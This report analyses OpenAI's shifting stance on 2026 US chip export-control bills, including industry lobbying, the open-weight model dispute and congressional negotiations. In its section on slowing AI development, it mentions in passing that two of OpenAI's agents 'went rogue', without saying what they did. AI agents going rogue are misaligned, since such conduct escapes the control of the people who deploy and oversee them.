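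OpenAI's conduct in the Pentagon dispute offers a small clue to its view of the chip bills. In that dispute, it sided with ITI but also spoke for itself. Connie LaRossa, who works on its national security policy, told a conference that the company was trying to get the label removed from Anthropic, Reuters reported. On the chip bills, OpenAI left public comment to ITI. If it had firmly agreed with ITI, it could have said so with little risk, because both Nvidia and the White House would have been pleased. It is therefore more likely that OpenAI was undecided, or supported the bills but did not want to say so publicly, than that it firmly opposed them.

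OpenAI's silence still mattered, because a congressional aide could reasonably have counted the company among the bills' opponents after ITI announced that its members were aligned and Axios named OpenAI as one of them. OpenAI could have corrected that impression in a sentence without leaving the association, but it does not appear to have done so. Its dues also helped pay for ITI's work, whatever it thought of the letter.

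Among large technology companies, OpenAI's silence was normal. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta do not appear to have taken public positions of their own on the 2026 bills. Microsoft and Amazon had backed the GAIN AI Act, but Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* describes each company involved as seeking rules that would give it an edge. Unlike that act, the 2026 bills did not offer buyers first claim on chips, so the cloud companies had less reason to annoy Nvidia by backing them.

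### The July dispute over open-weight models

OpenAI's public and private positions had also seemed to differ two months earlier, in an argument about Chinese AI models rather than chips. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. It matched the best American models in several areas. White House officials accused Moonshot of building it by distillation from an Anthropic model. They considered sanctions, trade bans and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder.

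OpenAI's public statements that week were friendly to open models. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that the company had not explained how the framework would work. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had not taken part in any conversations with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to a CNBC story preserved in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

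The next day Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. OpenAI is not among the 25 signatories of the original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Altman wrote that he was "glad to see this", and OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

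The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* pointed out that OpenAI's signature conflicted with the New York Times' reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models.

The conflict is real but narrower than it looks, because the full text, posted as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention China. It also treats unlawful copying of closed models as a legitimate concern and recommends "targeted" legal remedies. A company could sign this and still ask for sanctions on Moonshot over distillation. Brockman's denial covered only his own conversations and only a ban. OpenAI may therefore have said nothing false. But most readers would have taken its signature as opposition to the measures officials were then debating, and if the Times was right, OpenAI wanted some form of restriction.

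OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role, and it repeated its call for a national framework. According to The Decoder's summary, the reply did not address the reported lobbying. The Times based its later account of the debate on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Some of the industry sources may have worked for companies that disagreed with OpenAI, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Neither fact makes the report wrong, but OpenAI's critics had reason to describe its lobbying as unfavourably as they could.

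Anthropic faced the same allegation and declined to comment to the newspaper. In his July post, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. Like Brockman's denial, his does not rule out support for narrower restrictions. But Amodei also listed what he wanted, including action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, so officials and competitors could compare his public requests with whatever his lobbyists were asking for.

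Business interests explain most of the positions in this dispute. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies can run their own models, whereas free models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A columnist for Fortune (2026) rejected all the high-minded arguments against a ban and wrote that everyone making them had a financial stake. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way. It may have wanted to avoid being the only company besides Anthropic to oppose an industry that includes its own suppliers and customers. Signing also committed OpenAI to little, because more than 270 organisations had joined the letter by 3 August.

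OpenAI became blunter about Chinese competitors in the autumn. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Two weeks later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised businesses to prefer Western models for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of a Bloomberg story. Politico published its report on the company's silence less than a week after that. OpenAI was evidently willing to criticise Chinese AI in public, but it was much vaguer about what it wanted Washington to do.

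The July episode is a reason not to infer too much from OpenAI's public silence on chips, because the company may ask for things in private that it leaves out of its statements. But people involved in the debate over open models reportedly knew that OpenAI wanted restrictions, whereas an aide who wanted the company's help on chips found its position unclear even in private.

### What OpenAI's endorsement might have been worth

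Research on lobbying gives little reason to think one company's support decides a bill. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington. Policy had not changed on about 60 percent of them four years later, and the side with more money did not reliably win. Defenders of existing policy have an advantage because they need to stop a proposal only once, while its supporters have to get it through every stage. The chip bills fit this pattern well, since Nvidia and ITI needed to persuade only a few negotiators to drop them.

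In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), another political scientist, Geoffrey Lorenz, studied which bills congressional committees choose to consider. Committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters mattered much less. On this evidence, OpenAI would have added little to the coalition, because Anthropic already represented AI developers. A carmaker or a chip company might have added more.

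Neither study fits the case exactly. Bills that already have good prospects may attract varied supporters, so the variety does not necessarily influence the committee. The chip bills had also cleared the House committee by wide margins, and their remaining obstacles were the White House and a few congressional leaders. Silence is even harder to study, because researchers can usually count only the positions companies declare.

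The GAIN AI Act, a closer comparison, failed despite its corporate supporters, so OpenAI's endorsement would probably not have been enough to pass the 2026 bills over determined White House opposition. Anthropic's exit had removed a known dissenter from ITI, which made it easier for the association to claim that its remaining members agreed. OpenAI could still have disproved that claim by supporting even one of the bills while a member, which would have given the negotiators a reason to put less weight on ITI's letter.

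## OpenAI's support for the bills in November 2026 and what Congress did

On 12 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told members of Congress it supported tighter controls on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Kasanmascheff's summary of the story, Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and OpenAI had given its support privately. Semafor reported that OpenAI had been reluctant at first but then became more receptive.

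Like Politico's October report, the November report relies on unnamed people's descriptions of private conversations. But a policy paper that OpenAI had published a week earlier also supports it. In that paper, OpenAI called for stronger controls on both chips and the machines that make them.

### Support for the aims or for the bills

Accounts of the Bloomberg story differ slightly on what OpenAI supported. Kasanmascheff writes that the company supported a policy of tighter controls. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, writes that it supported an initiative in Congress, which is closer to supporting legislation. Kasanmascheff lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act as the bills lawmakers wanted to pass, but does not report that OpenAI endorsed any of them by name.

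On 15 September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was backing three bills on AI and biological weapons, including the Web of Biological Data Act and the Scale Biology Act (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). That same month, Lehane supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, and a spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had not endorsed the rest of the bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI does not appear to have published an endorsement of the chip bills, in whole or in part, by early December.

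The difference matters because the terms of the bills were still changing. Banks and Warren submitted an amendment to the AI OVERWATCH Act on 13 July that cut Congress's notice of a sale from 30 days to 15, according to Kasanmascheff. Republican senator Todd Young supported strong controls but questioned how powerful a chip should be before the restrictions applied. OpenAI could have told lawmakers it favoured tighter controls and still agreed with Young about the thresholds, or with ASML about servicing.

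Private support is harder for a bill's sponsors to use than a published letter, and OpenAI can add conditions to it later. Bloomberg's report partly solved the sponsors' problem, because after 12 November anyone in the talks could cite it against ITI's claim that its members were united in opposing the bills.

### The compute-campus blueprint

On 5 November, two days after the election, OpenAI released a National Community Compact and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, which it introduced in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. "Compute campus" is the company's new name for a data centre. The compact is a set of promises to the towns where OpenAI builds. The company said it would avoid nondisclosure agreements in its data-centre deals and make sure that residents did not pay for the data centres' electricity (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data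 centre deals after backlash*).

Kasanmascheff reports that in the blueprint, which contains its proposals for government policy, OpenAI supported stronger controls on chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The company argued that keeping America's chip advantage would make it easier for US developers to set a responsible pace for building the most advanced models, and would give the United States and its allies more time to improve safety standards, oversight and international coordination. OpenAI also called for building more American computing capacity and keeping up with China's investment.

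This was more specific than the single line OpenAI had published in June. The June plan had not mentioned equipment, which is the subject of the MATCH Act. OpenAI also now gave a reason for the controls, one that followed from its own safety work.

But OpenAI announced its change of position on chip exports in a paper about data centres, where few people would have looked for it. That was an odd choice if the company wanted credit in Congress for the change. Its summary of the two documents is about protecting local resources, creating jobs and guiding responsible development. Bass's article on the release covers noise, water, electricity and local hiring, and does not mention export controls.

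### Would a bigger lead let developers slow down?

Altman had already said on Capitol Hill on 29 July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, after two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The blueprint later linked that aim to chips.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made the same link in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". OpenAI and its rival Anthropic now gave Congress much the same reason for controls.

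In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asks how large a lead would be enough. Qian put the question to people in Washington who favoured stricter controls for this reason, and none had a clear answer. If nobody sets a figure, developers can always say the lead is still too small for them to slow down. Qian thinks American fear of losing a race leads people to overrate selective evidence of Chinese progress, so a larger measured lead might not reassure them.

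One measure of the American lead over China is compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, puts the ratio at nine to one. As AI systems take over more AI research, a developer with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. On Parrack's ratio, American developers could set aside two-thirds of their compute and still have three times as much as China.

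Parrack discusses several ways this could fail. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls might break down during the slowdown. The risk of controls breaking down is a good reason to enforce them and supports OpenAI's case for keeping the advantage. But if a nine-to-one advantage is already enough, developers do not need to wait for tighter controls before slowing down. OpenAI does not appear to have said what lead it would accept.

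Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November, in the last days of negotiations over the chip bills. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The essay was about shared safety standards and did not endorse the bills.

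### From the Huang reports to the Senate hearing

OpenAI changed its position during an unusually busy five weeks in Washington:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports on Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer |
| 1 November | Axios describes OpenAI's plans for after the election |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
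| 5 November | OpenAI publishes its compact and blueprint |
| 8 November | Huang acknowledges the affair to Nvidia's employees |
| 9 November | The lame-duck session opens |
| 12 November | Huang resigns; Bloomberg reports OpenAI's private support for tighter controls |
| 16 November | BIS releases its rule on rented chips |
| 19 November | Mast publishes the licensing records |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
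| 3 December | Senator Tim Scott approves adding the three bills to the defence bill; Huang testifies to Scott's committee |

The Huang affair affected the bills because it was partly about smuggling. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes this. Members of Congress who had been debating whether exporters could track their chips now had a prominent case to cite.

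The reports also raised doubts about the Commerce Department. Its agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 7 November the Times reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, including some with ties to blacklisted firms. These stories strengthened the argument for limits that Commerce could not relax.

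Huang's return gave Democrats another reason to vote against Nvidia. The company's board had said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but it changed its mind within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Schumer cited the reinstatement the same day as a reason for Congress to act.

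### Why did OpenAI change its position?

Nobody has published when OpenAI first told lawmakers it supported tighter controls, but it cannot have been later than 12 November. Seyfferth's article appeared at 00:55 German time on 13 November, which was 6:55 p.m. on 12 November in Washington. Bloomberg's story was out by then, and its reporters would have needed time to confirm it. OpenAI therefore almost certainly decided before Huang resigned, and certainly before Mast released the records or Nvidia reinstated Huang.

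Four explanations remain plausible:

| Possible reason | What OpenAI would probably have done | Dates that fit | Dates that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review already under way | Moved gradually, starting before the October report | Call for stronger controls on 2 June; policy work since August | Chip controls missing from the plans Axios listed on 1 November |
| The election | Prepared for a Democratic Congress and published after the vote | Blueprint on 5 November | Call for stronger controls five months before the vote |
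| Nvidia's weakened standing | Waited until Nvidia was in trouble, then spoke up | Blueprint a week after the first Huang report | The June call; no known retreat after Huang's return |
| Criticism after the October report | Clarified its position soon after 20 October | Blueprint 16 days later, Bloomberg's report 23 days later | Only a general statement on 20 October itself |

A review is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI had been considering the measures for months, and in June the company had called for stronger controls in principle. OpenAI also told Bass that it had been working on the community compact for months and had planned the announcement before the election. The sources may have wanted the decision to look more deliberate than it was, and the work on the compact does not show when OpenAI wrote the passage on chips. But a review would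 explain why the company could give lawmakers an answer in November.

The election probably affected when the review ended. Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI planned a policy campaign to align itself with the new Washington. Lehane's team had been collecting proposals for the campaign since August. Polls and forecasts already favoured Democrats in the House, so OpenAI could draft policies that Democrats would like before the result was known.

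But Lehane did not present chip controls as part of that campaign. The four groups of proposals in the Axios column covered "speed limits" for powerful AI, data centres, economic opportunity and international cooperation. If OpenAI had wanted to use chip controls to win over Democrats, it would probably have mentioned them to two of Washington's best-known political reporters. The election may have determined when OpenAI published its blueprint, but not what it wrote about chips.

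Criticism better explains the private message. The people who complained to Politico worked in or around Congress, so OpenAI could repair the relationship by calling their offices, without a public announcement that would annoy Nvidia. The weakness of this explanation is that critics had also accused the company of public silence, and a few lines in a paper about data centres did little to answer that. OpenAI's own staff had to ask what its policy was, as Noam Brown did on Slack.

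Nvidia's troubles may have made the decision less risky, but they are unlikely to have caused it. When OpenAI published the blueprint, the Times had run its first report, but Huang was still in charge and had not yet acknowledged the affair. OpenAI could have added a paragraph on chips that week, so the dates do not rule out Nvidia's troubles as the cause. But if they had been the main reason, OpenAI would have had cause to become vaguer again once Trump helped Huang return, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

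The lobbyist's remark in October about not challenging the president suggests another possibility. Once the White House had contributed language to the bills, supporting them was less of a challenge to Trump than it had been in August. This would fit the timing of the private message well, but only if OpenAI knew about the White House's contribution before the newspapers did.

These reasons can all be partly true. The review seems to have determined OpenAI's position, and with the lame-duck session approaching, a decision after November would have come too late to be useful. A dated record of OpenAI's first conversation with a sponsor would best help distinguish between the other explanations. If OpenAI had promised its support in September, for example, neither the Politico report nor the Huang affair could have been the reason.

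### Did the silence help Nvidia?

The bills' biggest advance before November came in July, when they were added to the Senate managers' package. OpenAI was saying very little about chips at the time.

Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) describes the Senate's defence bill as including versions of the three bills, but Kasanmascheff notes that the chip ban was still only a proposed Senate amendment on 23 November. The defence bill that the House had passed contained nothing comparable. This omission was the bills' clearest setback of the year, but nothing connects it to OpenAI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three without the company's public support, so the lack of that support was not an obvious reason for the full House to leave them out.

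The negotiators still had to choose between a Senate proposal and a House text that omitted it. OpenAI's silence could have done the most harm at that stage, but by then the company had privately told lawmakers its position. Nvidia may have benefited in September and October, when OpenAI's silence made ITI's claim of a consensus easier to believe. But no decisive vote took place in those weeks, so any benefit ended before it could affect the outcome.

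### Did OpenAI's return help the bills?

The GAIN AI Act offers the best comparison:

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies in support | Microsoft and Anthropic publicly, Amazon privately | Anthropic publicly, OpenAI reportedly in private |
| House leaders | White House lobbied them against it; they left it out | Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported chip limits in the defence bill |
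| White House | Campaigned against it | Opposed the bills in August, then contributed language |
| Nvidia's chief executive | Meeting the president and congressional leaders | Answering senators' questions about smuggling and export rules |
| Result | Dropped from the defence bill | Approved by leaders for the final package |

The coalition of technology companies was, if anything, stronger in 2025, when the bill failed. Microsoft and Amazon are bigger than OpenAI and spend more in Washington. The important changes were among the people who controlled the final text. Johnson's support mattered more than any company's because House leaders had helped keep the GAIN AI Act out a year earlier.

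The election also changed Republican leaders' calculations. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and promised to investigate Nvidia and the Trump administration. If Republicans dropped the bills in December, Democrats would bring them back in January. By passing them first, Republicans could take some of the credit and keep some control over the wording.

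Eastland's account of the final agreement does not mention OpenAI and treats the bills as a sign of how far Washington had turned against Nvidia since Huang's resignation. Nvidia also had less at stake in China for the time being. It earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, about 2 percent of its revenue. At the hearing, Huang agreed that the best chips should go to American companies first, so Banks asked why Nvidia had fought his bill the year before. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

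OpenAI may have helped in smaller ways. Support from one of Nvidia's biggest customers could have reassured negotiators who worried that the bills would damage the whole industry, and it may have discouraged attempts to weaken the text. The bills went through the last round with few changes, according to Eastland, and the best-known concession was to chip equipment makers. But the scandal, the election and the House leaders' support were all helping the bills at the same time. OpenAI's contribution is too small to separate from theirs, and the bills would probably have reached the final package without it.

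### Where the bills stood in early December

House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the three bills, but they still needed the consent of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on Thursday 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The people who described the talks to Eastland expected the leaders to release the full defence bill within days.

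By 5 December the leaders had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. But the bills had got through the stage when the White House usually asks for last changes, which is when the GAIN AI Act had failed.

A veto looked unlikely, since the main ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act matched Trump's own policy on Blackwell chips. He had a stronger reason to object to the MATCH Act. Kasanmascheff reports Triolo's warning that it could endanger the trade truce with China. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other matters, but Congress overrode him with two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

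Congress had until 3 January to finish work on the bills. If it did not, the November rule on rented chips would be the main new restriction in place. BIS was taking comments on that rule until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
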